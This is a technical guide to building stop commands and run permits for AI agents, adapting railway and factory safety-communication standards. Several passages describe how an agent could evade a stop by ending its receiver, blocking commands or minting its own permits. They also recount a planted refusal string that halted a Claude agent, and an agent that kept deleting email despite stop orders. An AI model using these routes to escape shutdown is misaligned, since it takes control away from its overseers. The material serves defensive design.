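# How to encode and authenticate stop commands for AI agents

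## What a stop command must withstand

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running code, sending email or moving money, and other software carries them out. A stop command is any signal meant to pause, interrupt or shut down an agent. An override replaces the agent's decision with a human's, or lifts a restriction on the agent, as when an operator allows a halted agent to resume.

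AI agents are harder to stop than a program on one's own computer, because many of them run on distant machines, act through other companies' services and read text written by strangers. Stopping an agent can go wrong in two ways. In a false stop, the agent halts although no authorised person or mechanism intended it to. In a missed stop, somebody intended a stop, but the agent does not halt in time. Railway and factory engineers dealt with both failures long before AI agents existed, because they had to send stop commands over imperfect wires and radio links. Much of their experience, though not all, applies to agents.

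### From the button to the halt

Suppose an operator sees an agent deleting the wrong customer records and clicks "stop" on a web dashboard. The operator and the dashboard are the source of the command. The click becomes a message, which crosses a channel made up of a browser, the public internet, a cloud provider's equipment and perhaps a queue where it waits behind other messages. The receiver, the component at the other end, must check that the message is genuine, current and addressed to this agent. It then triggers the mechanism that halts the agent, for instance by having the operating system end the agent's process.

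A stop command can succeed at one stage and fail at the next. The dashboard may show "stopped" as soon as the message is sent, even if it never arrives. The receiver may accept the command and end one process while another that the agent started earlier keeps deleting records. Delays at each stage also add up. An agent that deletes ten records a second will delete three hundred more if the stop takes half a minute.

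### The forms in use today

Stop commands differ mainly in how much cooperation they need from the agent. A chat message needs the most. It is an in-band signal, meaning that the model reads the user's "stop" in the same stream as all its other input. The agent has to act on the command itself, so the result depends on how the model interprets the text and on whether the agent's software delivers the message before the current run of actions ends. One OpenClaw agent kept deleting its owner's email while the owner typed orders to stop.

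A cancel call is a structured message from one program to another. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools, includes one. The calling program gives the ID of the request it wants to end and may add a reason. The message has no field that proves who sent it, so any proof must come from the connection. A tool server should stop work when the call arrives, but may ignore it if the request is unknown, already complete or impossible to cancel. The specification calls this style of message "fire and forget". The server should also ignore a malformed call, so a stop damaged in transit can be lost without raising an alarm.

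Calls that cancel an agent's whole task are not much more reliable. Redpanda's *rpk ai agent a2a task cancel*, the manual page for one company's command, describes cancellation as cooperative and warns that the agent may already have finished. Under the Agent Client Protocol, a receiver that does not cancel a request sends its normal response. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for cancelling agent tasks, requires the caller to hold an authorisation but qualifies the result with "if supported". Such calls are a reasonable way to free unneeded resources, but they are weak protection against an agent that is doing harm.

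Operating-system signals depend less on the agent. On Linux, a program can catch or ignore SIGTERM, whereas SIGKILL ends the process without running any more of its code. Neither signal reaches a job that the agent has already started on another machine. An administrator can instead revoke the credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) that the agent uses to reach mail, databases or payment systems. The agent keeps running but can no longer act in those systems. However, a service that checks only a token's expiry date will accept a revoked token until that date. Cutting the power doesn't depend on any software on the machine, but it leaves the agent's work half done and doesn't stop copies running elsewhere.

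### Two failures, three causes

Noise or malfunction, an outsider and the agent itself can each produce either failure.

| | Noise or malfunction | An outsider | The agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False stop** | A dropped connection counts as a cancellation. | Someone plants a halting phrase on a web page that the agent reads. | The agent quotes the stop phrase in a summary, and its own software obeys. |
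| **Missed stop** | The command arrives after the payment has gone out. | An attacker blocks the command on its way. | The agent ends the receiver's process while clearing memory. |

Ordinary network trouble can trigger a stop that nobody intended. When the Model Context Protocol runs over a streaming web connection, closing the response stream is the cancel signal, and the server must treat a client's disconnection as a cancellation. A laptop that loses its Wi-Fi therefore sends the same signal as a user who cancels on purpose. The specification also warns that network delay can make a cancellation arrive after the work is complete.

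Outsiders have halted trains in Poland and Taiwan by forging radio stop signals, and one stopped an AI agent just by editing a Wikipedia talk page. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had published a test string that made Claude end its response with a refusal, so that developers could check how their applications handled one. Someone put the string on a talk page that a scheduled Claude agent read. According to *The Refusal String Attack* (2026), the agent's session then ended every time it fetched the page, and finding the cause took twelve hours because the session left no error and looked like any other silent crash. Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* records that Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026. The string was not designed as a stop command, but it worked as one because software acted on it wherever it appeared.

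The cases in the agent's column don't require ill will. An agent that cleans up a crowded machine may remove the receiver along with everything else. An agent that has learned to value finishing its task could remove it deliberately, with the same result.

Measures that keep a receiver from missing genuine stop commands tend to make it more likely to halt the agent wrongly, and vice versa. If the receiver halts the agent at the slightest irregularity, any vandal who can cause one can stop the agent. But a receiver that requires flawless proof will reject a genuine command with one damaged bit.

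### Two standards and their list of errors

EN 50159 is the European railway standard for safety-related messages between pieces of equipment, such as a signalling centre and a train, over a network that may not have been designed for safety. It does not specify the network, the equipment attached to it or which data count as safety-related. A new edition replaces the 2010 edition. The formal vote on it ended on 8 May 2026, and the catalogue entry, *Railway applications* (2026), lists 9 July 2026 as the publication date.

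IEC 61784-3 serves a similar purpose for fieldbuses, the networks that link sensors, controllers and motors in factories and process plants. Its fourth edition, the IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2021, amended 2024), sets out common principles and then safety profiles for particular network technologies. Under the standard, implementing a profile in an ordinary device does not make it a safety device, so borrowing a message format is not enough to claim the safety that goes with it.

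Neither standard covers AI agents, but there is a precedent for using the railway standard, EN 50159, in another field. Alanen, Hietikko and Malm (2004), in *Safety of Digital Communications in Machines*, judged it practical for machine automation too, and found that wireless links added no new types of message error and only changed how likely the existing types were.

That stability makes the list of errors useful. The draft of the new railway edition, *Railway Applications* (2025), names twenty-two hazardous events, from broken wires, ageing hardware and lightning to wire-tapping. It reduces their effects on messages to seven basic errors, which a receiver can check for without knowing what caused them.

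| Error | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | The data in a message change. | Agent 12 becomes agent 13, and the wrong agent halts. |
| Repetition | A single message arrives more than once. | An old "resume" arrives again and restarts a halted agent. |
| Deletion (in IEC 61784-3, loss) | A message disappears from the stream. | The stop never arrives. |
| Insertion | An additional message enters the stream. | A command from a test system reaches a live agent. |
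| Re-sequencing | The order of messages changes. | "Resume, stop" arrives as "stop, resume", and the agent runs on. |
| Delay | A message arrives later than intended. | The stop arrives after the last record has gone. |
| Masquerade | Someone designs an inserted message to look authentic. | An outsider forges the operator's stop. |

IEC 61784-3 adds addressing errors, in which a message reaches the wrong participant. Alanen and colleagues add inconsistency, in which several receivers end up with different views of the same message. If an agent runs as several processes, some may stop while others carry on. A receiver can inspect a damaged or repeated message, but if a single stop command is deleted, the receiver has nothing to inspect.

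The railway standard also sorts networks by how far a designer can trust them. Category 1 covers closed networks with known and fixed participants, fixed characteristics and a negligible risk of unauthorised access. Category 2 networks are open, but the risk of unauthorised access is still negligible. In Category 3 that risk is real, and separate cybersecurity standards also apply. A stop command that crosses the public internet belongs in Category 3. An isolated laboratory network may not qualify for Category 1 if the agent can install software or open new connections, because either could change the configuration that Category 1 requires to be fixed.

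According to *Railway Applications*, compliance with EN 50159 does not protect against "intentional or unintentional misuse coming from authorized sources", which the wider safety case has to address. An agent is usually an authorised user of the network that carries its stop command, so the railway standard does not protect against much of what is listed in the agent's column in the table of failures.

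### The black channel

Under the black channel principle, the designer assumes that the path can introduce any error and puts all the safety checks at its two ends, rather than trying to make the path safe by examining every cable, router and program on it. The sending end adds information to each message, and the receiving end uses it to detect errors.

OPC Foundation's *Overview of OPC UA Safety* describes a working system in which two safety devices exchange data across an ordinary industrial network whose routers, switches and communication software meet no functional-safety standard. The checks at the ends have to catch random interference, hardware faults and systematic malfunctions in the software between them, so only the safety functions at the ends need a safety assessment, according to the OPC Foundation. The sender cannot detect communication errors, so the receiver does all the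 detection and discards every faulty message.

An agent's software is an extreme example of a communication path that nobody can certify. No one can predict what a large language model will do with every possible input, and the tools around it may belong to other companies and change without notice. Under the black channel principle, this software doesn't have to be proven safe, provided that the receiver and the halting mechanism lie outside it. The assessor can then focus on a comparatively small program that checks a message and ends a process. A typed "stop" doesn't meet this condition because the model itself has to check the command.

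The analogy is limited because an attacker, or an agent with reason to keep running, could drop only the stop commands, which a faulty router would not do. For an agent, "any error" therefore has to include deliberate ones. IEC states that its standard provides no security requirements, and the OPC Foundation calls for a separate threat and risk analysis of the finished system.

### Checksums, tags, signatures and safety levels

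A cyclic redundancy check, or CRC, is a checksum for detecting accidental changes. The sender treats the bits of the message as one number, divides it by a fixed divisor using arithmetic without carrying, and attaches the remainder. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the results differ. Anyone can compute a CRC, so a person who alters a message can attach a new CRC that matches.

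The word "masquerade" can mislead an assessor because sources define it differently. Alanen and colleagues describe it as a mix-up between safety-related and other messages, while the railway definition includes intent. The OPC Foundation lists masquerade among the errors that its sequence number, sender identifiers and CRC detect. Those measures suit an accidental mix-up, but a forger who can read the traffic can copy the identifiers, continue the numbering and compute the CRC.

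A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag that the sender computes from the message and a secret key shared only with the receiver. The receiver recomputes the tag and checks that the two match. A forger without the key cannot in practice produce a valid tag, but the receiver can, and so can anyone who steals the receiver's key.

A digital signature uses two keys. The sender makes the tag with a private key, and the receiver checks it with a public key that cannot make new tags. An intruder who reads everything stored in the receiver therefore still cannot sign a command. Neither a signature nor a MAC shows that a message is new, because the tag on an old "resume" command remains valid. Engineers call it a replay when the receiver accepts such a message.

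A safety integrity level (SIL) grades how rarely a safety function, such as "halt the agent on command", may fail dangerously, from 1, the least demanding, to 4. The OPC Foundation repeats a caution from the underlying standard, IEC 61508, that a SIL is not a property of a system or component. A "SIL 3 system" is one that can potentially support functions up to SIL 3. Functions with different SILs can share a network. On an automated train, one bus may carry control data at SIL 4, automatic-operation data at SIL 2 and diagnostic data with no SIL, and a stop command could likewise share a network with an agent's log messages. Where halting counts as the safe outcome, a SIL does not limit false stops, so a receiver that halts a healthy agent ten times a day can still meet its SIL. The designer has to limit false stops separately.

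## Deciding what happens when no signal arrives

When no signal arrives, the operator may have sent nothing, or someone may be blocking a stop command. The receiver cannot distinguish these cases, so the designer has to decide in advance how the receiver should treat silence.

### Stop on command or run by permit

In the simpler design, the agent runs until the receiver gets a stop command, so a blocked command causes a missed stop. In the alternative, the operator's side keeps sending run permits, short-lived messages that each let the agent continue a little longer. If no valid permit arrives within a set period, called the watchdog time, the receiver stops the agent. The operator can halt the agent by no longer sending permits, but a blocked permit causes a false stop.

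Authentication cannot fix the first design, because a MAC or signature lets the receiver check only the messages that arrive. *A Formal Security Analysis of ERTMS Train to Trackside Protocols* (Chothia, De Ruiter and Thomas, 2016) examines the radio link between European trains and the radio block centre, the trackside computer that tells each train how far it may go. The researchers used ProVerif, a program that searches a protocol for attacks by someone who controls the network. In their model, a train sent three messages, each with a MAC and a timestamp. The attacker could not insert, replay or reorder messages, but could delete one unnoticed, because the receiver accepts any timestamp later than the last. Chothia and colleagues recommend adding a counter, so that the receiver can detect a missing message from a skipped number. But the receiver sees the skipped number only when a later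 message arrives, so a counter cannot reveal that an attacker is jamming the whole link.

Acknowledgements have a similar weakness. If the operator's dashboard gets no reply to a stop command, the network may have lost the command or only the reply. Either way, the operator knows something is wrong but has no working channel to act through.

An agent that relies on run permits stops when its messages are blocked. To keep it running, an attacker would have to forge new permits, which authentication can prevent. However, anyone who can cut the connection can halt every agent that depends on it. This is a nuisance for most office work, but it is unacceptable where people's safety depends on the agent continuing to run. Alanen and colleagues single out systems in which continued operation is the safe state, such as drive-by-wire vehicles, as the ones that most need extra defences in their architecture.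 Similarly, if an agent controls the cooling of a hospital's medicine store, a simple thermostat should take over when the agent's permits run out.

The two designs work well together. A stop command halts the agent almost at once if the connection is healthy. If the command cannot get through, the agent stops a little later because its permits are missing.

The encoding has to match what the agent should do when no signal arrives. In OPC UA Safety, the industrial protocol from the OPC Foundation, the receiver sets the safety data to binary zeros when its timer expires, so zero has to mean "stop". If the field were instead called "stop requested", with 1 for yes, a timeout would set it to 0 and the agent would keep running. An application that needs to distinguish "no data" from a genuine zero can add a field to the accompanying non-safety data that is 1 in normal operation. The agent could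 then log whether the operator ordered a stop or the connection failed.

### Setting the watchdog time

The harm an agent can do limits how long the watchdog time can be. If the agent does harm at a rate r, the watchdog time is W, and the halting mechanism needs a further time S, the agent can do at most r × (W + S) of harm after the operator's side sends its last permit. For example, suppose an agent deletes ten records a second and its owner will accept losing at most 40. The agent must halt within four seconds, so if ending its process takes half a second, the watchdog time can be at most 3.5 seconds.

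Network loss and delay set the lower limit on the watchdog time. If permits leave every T seconds and take up to D seconds to arrive, a receiver that should stop only after n losses in a row needs a watchdog time longer than nT + D. With one permit per second and delays of up to 0.4 seconds, stopping after three losses requires more than 3.4 seconds, so a watchdog time of 3.5 seconds satisfies both limits. Waiting for a fourth loss would require more than 4.4 seconds, which is too long for this agent.

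Both formulas count from when the operator's side creates a permit, not from when it arrives. If the receiver instead restarted a 3.5-second timer at each arrival, an attacker who controls the network could pass on one permit every three seconds and keep the rest. After an hour, the attacker would have delivered 1,200 permits and kept 2,400, enough to run the agent for two more hours after the operator stops sending them. The kept permits are genuine and arrive in the right order, so the receiver can detect the delay only by checking their age. To do that, the receiver and the operator's side need a shared time reference. In European train control, the train's clock is the reference, and the radio block centre sets its own clocks to match.

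Short-lived credentials can also serve as run permits. An access token that expires after an hour unless the operator's side renews it gives a watchdog time of one hour. The agent in the example could delete 36,000 records in that time.

Harm per second is a poor measure for an agent that can do all its damage in one action, such as a large payment. No watchdog timeout is short enough to prevent such an action, so the payment service should require a separate permit for each large payment.

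### Random losses and shared outages

Suppose the operator's side sends one permit per second and the network loses each one independently with probability 0.001. The chance of losing two given consecutive permits is one in a million, so a receiver that stops after two losses in a row will halt a healthy agent about once every million seconds, or 12 days. In general, the average number of permits sent until the network loses n in a row is (1 − pⁿ) / (pⁿ(1 − p)), where p is the probability of losing one. For small p, this is close to 1/pⁿ.

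| Losses in a row before the receiver stops the agent | Average time to a false stop, one agent | Average time to a false stop, 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 minutes | 0.1 seconds |
| 2 | 12 days | 100 seconds |
| 3 | 32 years | 28 hours |
| 4 | 32,000 years | 3 years |

A company that tested a single agent for a year under the three-loss rule would probably see no false stops. With 10,000 agents, it would see almost one a day. If that is too many, the operator's side can send permits more often, so that the receiver can tolerate more losses in the same time. At two permits per second, a watchdog time of 3.5 seconds lets the receiver wait for six losses before stopping the agent, but the fleet then needs 20,000 messages a second instead of 10,000.

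These figures hold only if losses are independent, and real networks often lose messages in clusters. While a router restarts, every permit sent through it is lost. A network could have the same average loss of one permit in a thousand, but lose them all in a single 86-second outage each day. That outage would stop the agent daily, whether the receiver waits for two losses or eighty. Sending permits more often doesn't help, because the outage blocks the extra ones too.

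A shared outage also stops the whole fleet at once. Suppose the permits for all 10,000 agents cross one router, which fails for ten seconds once a month. Under the three-loss rule, the independent model predicts about 315 false stops a year across the fleet, but the router's failures alone cause 120,000.

A record of past outages and their lengths is therefore much more useful to an assessor than an average loss rate, because it shows how many outages would have outlasted a given watchdog time. Sending each permit over two routes can help more than lengthening the watchdog time, since the receiver needs only one copy. The routes must not share equipment, though, and two connections to the same cloud provider may well share some.

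### The train rule for lost radio contact

The European Train Control System uses both designs. The radio block centre can send a train an emergency stop, which Chothia and colleagues found carries no authentication, and the train can also react when it goes too long without a safe message from the centre. The parameter T_NVCONTACT sets the time limit, according to *T_NVCONTACT*, an entry from the EU's rail agency (ERA), and M_NVCONTACT selects the reaction. The European Railway Agency's *Degraded situations (DEG)*, a chapter of a handbook for drivers, lists the possible reactions as a train trip (immediate emergency braking), a service brake application (the brake used for ordinary stops) or no reaction.

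If the service brake comes on, it releases when the train stops or as soon as a new consistent message arrives, so a brief gap may only slow the train. A train that has stopped without new authority to move must wait until the signaller lets it continue.

Chothia and colleagues found that the default in version 3.5.0 of the system specification was no reaction, with no time limit, so a train that stops receiving messages carries on. This default has limited effect, because the equipment on board uses it only if no other value is available, as ERA's *Default value* explains. ERA's *National values* adds that a train receives each railway administration's own values when it enters that administration's network.

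The national values that have been used do set a limit. DB Netz (2022), then the operator of most German track, listed 40 seconds followed by forced service braking. The Swedish rules in *Signaleringsprinciper. Nationella värden ERTMS* (2015) set 100 seconds and the service brake for Levels 2 and 3, the versions of the system that give trains their authority by radio. At 200 km/h, a train covers 2.2 kilometres in 40 seconds and 5.6 kilometres in 100.

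The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/693* (2026) lists version 4.0.0 of the specification as mandatory. The 2016 finding is about an earlier version, so an assessor should check the default in version 4.0.0 and the national values stored on the train.

The German table describes T_NVCONTACT as the time since the radio block centre created the last message received. Counting from the message's creation defeats the hoarding attack.

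Forty seconds would be far too long for the agent that deletes records. A train can wait that long partly because its movement authority ends at a fixed point on the track, and passing that point triggers a trip. The time limit mainly guards against dangers that arise on track the train already has permission to use. A designer can similarly cap an agent's permit at, for example, 20 deletions, which limits the harm even if the watchdog time has to be long.

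The time limit doesn't apply in areas the system has identified as radio holes, where no signal is expected. Operators of agents will want a similar exemption for planned network maintenance, but the original problem returns while the exemption lasts. Anyone who can forge a maintenance notice can switch off the watchdog, so the notice needs a fixed end time and the same protection as a permit.

### What "stopped" should mean

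Stopping an agent in the middle of a task can itself do harm. Machine builders face the same problem, and IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* describes how these work on a robot arm. Each category has a rough equivalent for a software agent.

| Category | Robot arm | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
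| 0 | The arm loses power immediately. | The receiver kills the process and cuts its access at once. |
| 1 | The arm comes to an orderly stop and then loses power. | The receiver blocks new work, allows a fixed time to finish or undo the current step, then kills the process and cuts its access. |
| 2 | The arm stops but keeps its power. | The agent pauses with its process, memory and credentials intact. |

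Category 2 is convenient when an operator wants to ask a question and then let the work continue, but it is not meant for emergencies. *Stop Category*, by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, restricts category 2 to changes of operating mode and allows only categories 0 and 1 for a shutdown when there is danger.

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a sheet of glass when its permits run out. A category 0 stop may jolt the arm off its path and break the glass, while a category 1 stop lets the arm brake smoothly before its power is cut. If a person is within reach, the arm's stopping distance matters more than the glass, and the designer has to work out which category makes that distance shorter.

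Suppose a software agent is converting 5,000 customer records to a new format. If it has grouped the changes into one transaction, which a database applies entirely or not at all, a category 0 stop does little damage because the database discards the unfinished transaction. Category 1 suits an agent that saves each record separately, because an abrupt halt would leave records in two formats, and other programs may fail on one of them. Category 1 also suits changes that span two systems, which are even harder to recover from. If an agent is halted after taking money out of an account at one bank but before paying it into an account at another, neither bank's database can complete or reverse the transfer by itself.

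The agent should not manage its own clean-up, since its behaviour may be the reason for the stop. A simple recovery program outside the agent can use a log to finish or undo the current step. The deadline has to hold even if the clean-up is incomplete. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1* equates category 1 with the SS1-t function, in which a motor drive gets a set time to slow down before it loses torque.

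Clean-up time counts towards S in the harm formula if the agent can still act during it. In the earlier example, a two-second clean-up would reduce the watchdog time from 3.5 seconds to 1.5. The receiver would then stop the agent after a single lost permit, and a permit is lost every 17 minutes on average. The watchdog time can stay at 3.5 seconds if the receiver blocks new deletions before the clean-up begins.

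Manufacturers and railways often soften the stop that follows a lost signal. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Response when canceling safe communication* warns that losing the safety connection can stop a system abruptly, because all the data bits fall to zero and every enabled safety function activates. Users can configure a controlled stop instead. A Siemens machine-tool manual, *Interaction with other functions*, allows the machine to delay clearing its safety outputs after a communication failure, unless the current settings are there to protect people. The German and Swedish railways chose to apply the service brake rather than trip the train.

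The same approach makes sense for agents. Most missing permits will be due to network trouble, so a category 1 stop is a sensible default. Category 0 is better where another second of activity could injure someone or cause irreversible damage. An explicit stop command can let the operator choose between the two.

IEC 62745 covers cableless machine controls, specifically the link between an operator's control station and the machine's control system, and sets specific requirements for portable stations (IEC, 2017). It does not prescribe a communication protocol, so the designer must choose one (iTeh Standards, *IEC 62745:2017*, 2017). Its key terms include active stop, which in radio controls follows a command, and passive stop, which follows the loss of valid signals. A draft revision also covers cybersecurity, unauthorised use and checks that a command affects only the intended device (iTeh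 Standards, *prEN IEC 62745:2025*, 2025).

A passive stop is easy to justify for a robot with a portable control. If the operator walks behind a steel cabinet and the signal fades, the operator can no longer stop the arm by radio, so the arm should not keep moving. The same rule halts an AI agent that gets its permits from the operator's laptop whenever someone closes the lid. That is right for an agent that needs constant supervision, but one that has to work overnight should get its permits from a server that stays on.

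### Permits from the operator's side

Many computer systems have a watchdog that checks for a heartbeat, a regular signal from the program it monitors. Heartbeats are good for detecting crashes, but they show only that the program is running, not that anyone wants it to run. The OpenClaw agent that went on deleting its owner's email could have sent normal heartbeats the whole time.

The agent must not be able to create its own permits. If it can, a bug or a deliberate act can keep it running after the operator has stopped issuing them, whether or not the network works. Digital signatures prevent this if the private key stays with the operator. Hash chains also prevent it and require less computation, while still letting the receiver check permits it could not have created.

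If a server sends permits automatically, the operator's "stop" click still has to reach that server. If the server keeps sending permits until it receives the click, anyone who blocks the click causes a missed stop, just as in the simpler design. A switch wired directly to the server avoids that network link. Alternatively, the server can require the operator to confirm periodically that the agent may continue. The interval between confirmations is then a second watchdog time, which the designer has to weigh in the same way as the first. With an eight-hour interval, the agent can work through the night, but someone who blocks the operator's connection in the evening can keep it running until morning.

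## Building a message that exposes transmission errors

If a run permit contained only the word "run", the receiver couldn't tell whether it was a minute old, damaged or meant for another agent. Each extra field gives the receiver something to check, but exposes only some of the errors on the railway and factory lists.

### One field at a time

A CRC exposes changed bits, but it is no help against a permit that arrives intact at the wrong time or place.

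A sequence number rises by one with each message. If number 57 arrives twice, the receiver discards the second copy, and it also discards 57 if it arrives after 58. If 59 follows 57, 58 is missing. The number has to be long enough not to repeat while old messages are still in the network. At one permit a second, an eight-bit number repeats after 256 seconds, so a permit that a faulty router held for just over four minutes could be accepted as the next one due. A 32-bit number takes 136 years to repeat.

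A timestamp can expose a late stream, but its accuracy depends on the clocks. The draft text in iTeh Standards' *EN 50159:2026* (2026) distinguishes an absolute timestamp, which refers to a time common to all participants, from a relative one, which refers to one participant's own clock. Suppose a receiver must reject every permit older than 3.5 seconds, but its clock may be two seconds fast or slow. A slow clock could make a 3.5-second-old permit appear only 1.5 seconds old, so the receiver has to reject any permit that appears older than 1.5 seconds. But if the clock is two seconds fast, a new permit appears two seconds old, so the receiver rejects it and stops a healthy agent.

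The sender's identity lets an agent detect a permit from a test server, and the receiver's identity lets it detect one meant for a different agent. The time limit is the only one of these defences that works when no message arrives. It is the watchdog time, which the receiver stores, so the message doesn't need a field for it.

An acknowledgement returned to the sender can also expose corruption, but an amendment to IEC 61784-3 (IEC, 2024) sets two conditions. The acknowledgement must include the original data or information about them, and the receiver must not act until the exchange is complete. Waiting is reasonable for "resume", where a delay only loses working time, but a stop command should take effect before the receiver acknowledges it.

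The amendment also limits the protection the other fields provide against inserted messages. Sequence numbers and timestamps expose an insertion only if different sources use different values. Two servers that both started counting at midnight and issued one permit a second would produce the same sequence numbers. A sender's identity exposes an insertion only if the source is invalid, so a permit that the right server issued by mistake still passes.

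### The matrix of errors and defences

Both standards include a table that matches errors to defences. The railway column below follows EN 50159-2, an earlier part of the railway standard, as Alanen and colleagues reproduce it. The other column comes from the OPC Foundation's *Safety measures*, which shows how OPC UA Safety covers the errors in IEC 61784-3. In that column, "monitoring number" means a sequence number, and "provider" means the sender of the safety data.

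| Error | Railway defences | OPC UA Safety's measures |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Sequence number, timestamp | Monitoring number, timeout |
| Deletion (loss) | Sequence number | Monitoring number, timeout |
| Insertion | Sequence number, source and destination identifiers, feedback message, identification procedure | Monitoring number |
| Re-sequencing (incorrect sequence) | Sequence number, timestamp | Monitoring number |
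| Corruption | Safety code, cryptographic techniques | CRC |
| Delay | Timestamp, timeout | Timeout |
| Masquerade | Feedback message, identification procedure, cryptographic techniques | Monitoring number, provider identifiers, CRC |
| Addressing | Not a separate error | Provider identifiers |

In an identification procedure, the participants check each other's identity before they start or before a particular message. A safety code is a checksum such as a CRC.

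The 2010 railway edition has a chapter on "threats to the transmission system" (Standards.ie, *EN 50159:2010*, 2010), whereas the draft of its successor uses the terms hazards and basic message errors. Both call the countermeasures defences. The new edition has been valid as an Estonian standard since 1 September 2026, according to Estonia's standards body, EVS (2026). An assessor of a new system should check the railway column against that edition, whose draft covers this in clause 7.4, "Applicability of defences".

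IEC 61784-3 uses the terms "communication errors" and "safety measures". Its term for a timeout is "time expectation", identifiers provide "connection authentication", and a CRC provides "data integrity assurance". The 2024 amendment replaced the table with one adapted from IEC 62280, the international counterpart of EN 50159. It also deleted one measure, the use of different data integrity systems, and changed the table's title from an overview of "effectiveness" to "typical relationships". The new title is more accurate because an entry in the table does not show that a particular implementation is adequate.

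Defences can be split across several layers of software. For example, when a train moves from one radio block centre's area to the next, the two centres exchange messages through several layers. According to *Formal Modeling and Initial Analysis of the 4SECURail Case Study* (2022), one layer adds sequence numbers and time information, while another prevents corruption, masquerade and insertion. When defences are split this way, the assessor has to confirm that each row of the table is covered by at least one layer.

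### The OPC UA Safety exchange

OPC UA Safety is a protocol with an open specification, which IEC also publishes as part 15 of *OPC Unified Architecture* (2025). According to the OPC Foundation's *OPC UA Safety* (2026), the protocol is based on PROFIsafe, a widely used safety protocol for factory networks. A SafetyProvider at one end supplies the data, and a SafetyConsumer at the other checks and uses them. For an agent, the operator's permit server would be the provider and the receiver would be the consumer.

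In the OPC Foundation's *Safety communication layer protocol*, the consumer starts each exchange with a short request containing its ID, a new monitoring number and one byte of flags. The request has no CRC, but the provider copies the ID and number into its response, so the consumer can detect damage to either when the response comes back.

| Field in the response | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
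| Safety data | 1 to 1,500 bytes | The content, such as "run" or "stop" |
| Flags | 1 byte | Orders such as "use the fail-safe values" |
| Provider identifiers | 12 bytes | Expose the wrong provider or an unexpected data layout |
| Consumer ID | 4 bytes | Helps to diagnose mix-ups between consumers |
| Monitoring number | 4 bytes | Exposes old, repeated and re-ordered responses |
| CRC | 4 bytes | Exposes corruption in any field above |

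The response can also carry non-safety data, which the CRC does not cover. This data could include an operator's typed reason for a stop, as long as the receiver never acts on it.

The provider identifiers include a signature of the data layout, computed from the data type's name and the number, types and order of its fields. The signature exposes cases where the provider and consumer interpret the same bytes differently, an error that no check on the bits can find. The specification gives the example of a vector in metres sent to a consumer that reads it as inches. In an agent's permit, a software update might change a limit of 20 deletions to a limit of 20 minutes. The signature would expose this mismatch if the developers also renamed the data type.

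OPC UA Safety sends no timestamp. The consumer starts a timer on its own clock just before it creates a request. Because the response cannot be older than the request, the timer gives an upper limit on the response's age, and the two ends need no shared time reference. Other protocols do send timestamps. For example, a Schneider Electric glossary lists a timestamp field in openSAFETY frames.

When a response with a new number arrives, the consumer first recomputes the CRC from the received bytes. It then compares the provider identifiers, the consumer ID and the monitoring number with the values it expects. If everything matches, it passes on the data, restarts the timer and sends the next request. Otherwise its reaction depends on the failure.

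| Failure | What the consumer does |
|---|---|
| The configuration lacks a required identifier. | It does not start the exchange. |
| The timer expires before a valid response arrives. | It sets the safety data to zero. The configuration determines whether an operator must acknowledge the error. |
| The CRC, an identifier or the number is wrong, for the first time in a long while. | It discards the response, logs the error and sends a new request, but lets the timer run on. |
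| One of these checks fails again too soon. | It sets the safety data to zero until an operator acknowledges the error. |

The OPC Foundation defines "too soon" as within six minutes for functions up to SIL 2, one hour for SIL 3 and ten hours for SIL 4. The consumer also starts this interval when the connection starts, so it tolerates no such error until the interval ends. An agent that uses the SIL 3 setting and restarts every half hour would never tolerate one.

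To acknowledge an error, the operator has to switch an input from off to on after the error has cleared. The consumer does not accept a button jammed in the "on" position until the input has gone off and on again. It would also reject a script that permanently answers "yes" on the operator's behalf.

A consumer that fetches data at intervals will miss a "stop" that appears for only half a second between two requests. The specification therefore has the provider hold an important value until the monitoring number has changed once or twice, depending on how the provider answers repeated requests. Alternatively, the provider can hold it for twice the consumer's timeout, which would be seven seconds for an agent with a watchdog time of 3.5 seconds. An agent's server does not need such precise timing and should hold "stop" until an authorised person lifts it.

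OPC UA Safety includes its numbers and identifiers in the message. A protocol can instead leave some of them out but still use them in the CRC calculation at both ends. The consolidated edition of IEC 61784-3 (IEC, 2024) includes worked models of this method. Omitting these values shortens the message, but a wrong number then shows up only as a wrong CRC, so a late permit and a damaged one look the same in the log.

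Unlike PROFIsafe, OPC UA Safety lets the safety application choose the provider's IDs while the system is running. The OPC Foundation says the established safety protocols do not allow this. A mobile robot can therefore use a single safety connection with one machine after another. Software that frequently creates and deletes agents also needs to choose IDs at runtime. However, if a bug selects the wrong server's ID, every later check will pass. A fixed identity is better for a long-lived agent because an assessor can verify it once.

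Copying software can also leave two machines with the same IDs, for example when a manufacturer clones one machine's control software for the next. OPC UA Safety solves this by having the manufacturer generate a new 128-bit base ID for each machine. Likewise, an administrator who copies a virtual machine with an agent on it should give the copy's receiver a new ID.

### One stop bit or an eight-bit code word

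Suppose the command itself is one bit, 0 for "run" and 1 for "stop". A single change turns one command into the other, so the Hamming distance between them is 1. Now suppose the commands are eight-bit code words:

- Run: 01011010
- Stop: 10010110

The eight-bit code words for "stop" and "run" differ in the first, second, fifth and sixth positions, so the Hamming distance between them is 4. Changing one, two or three bits of either word produces one of the 254 patterns that have no meaning, and the receiver discards it. If each bit changes independently with probability 0.001, a "stop" command sent as a single bit becomes "run" once in a thousand messages, while the code word for "stop" becomes the one for "run" about once in a trillion messages.

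Many faults do not change bits independently. If a fault randomizes all eight bits, the result will be the word for "run" one time in 256. Code words therefore complement a CRC but cannot replace it. OPC UA Safety sends the order to use fail-safe values as a single flag and relies on the CRC to protect it in transit. The CRC's protection ends once the receiver has checked the message, but a code word still protects the command in the receiver's memory.

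Discarding a damaged word is safer than replacing it with the nearest valid one. With a distance of 4, replacement corrects one change, but three changes could leave a "stop" one change away from "run", and the receiver would then replace it with "run". Discarding the word causes little disruption, because another permit is due within a second.

A greater distance is not always better. The patterns 01011010 and 10100101 differ in all eight bits, but a single fault that inverts the signal would turn one into the other. Inverting either pattern in the pair above produces a meaningless one.

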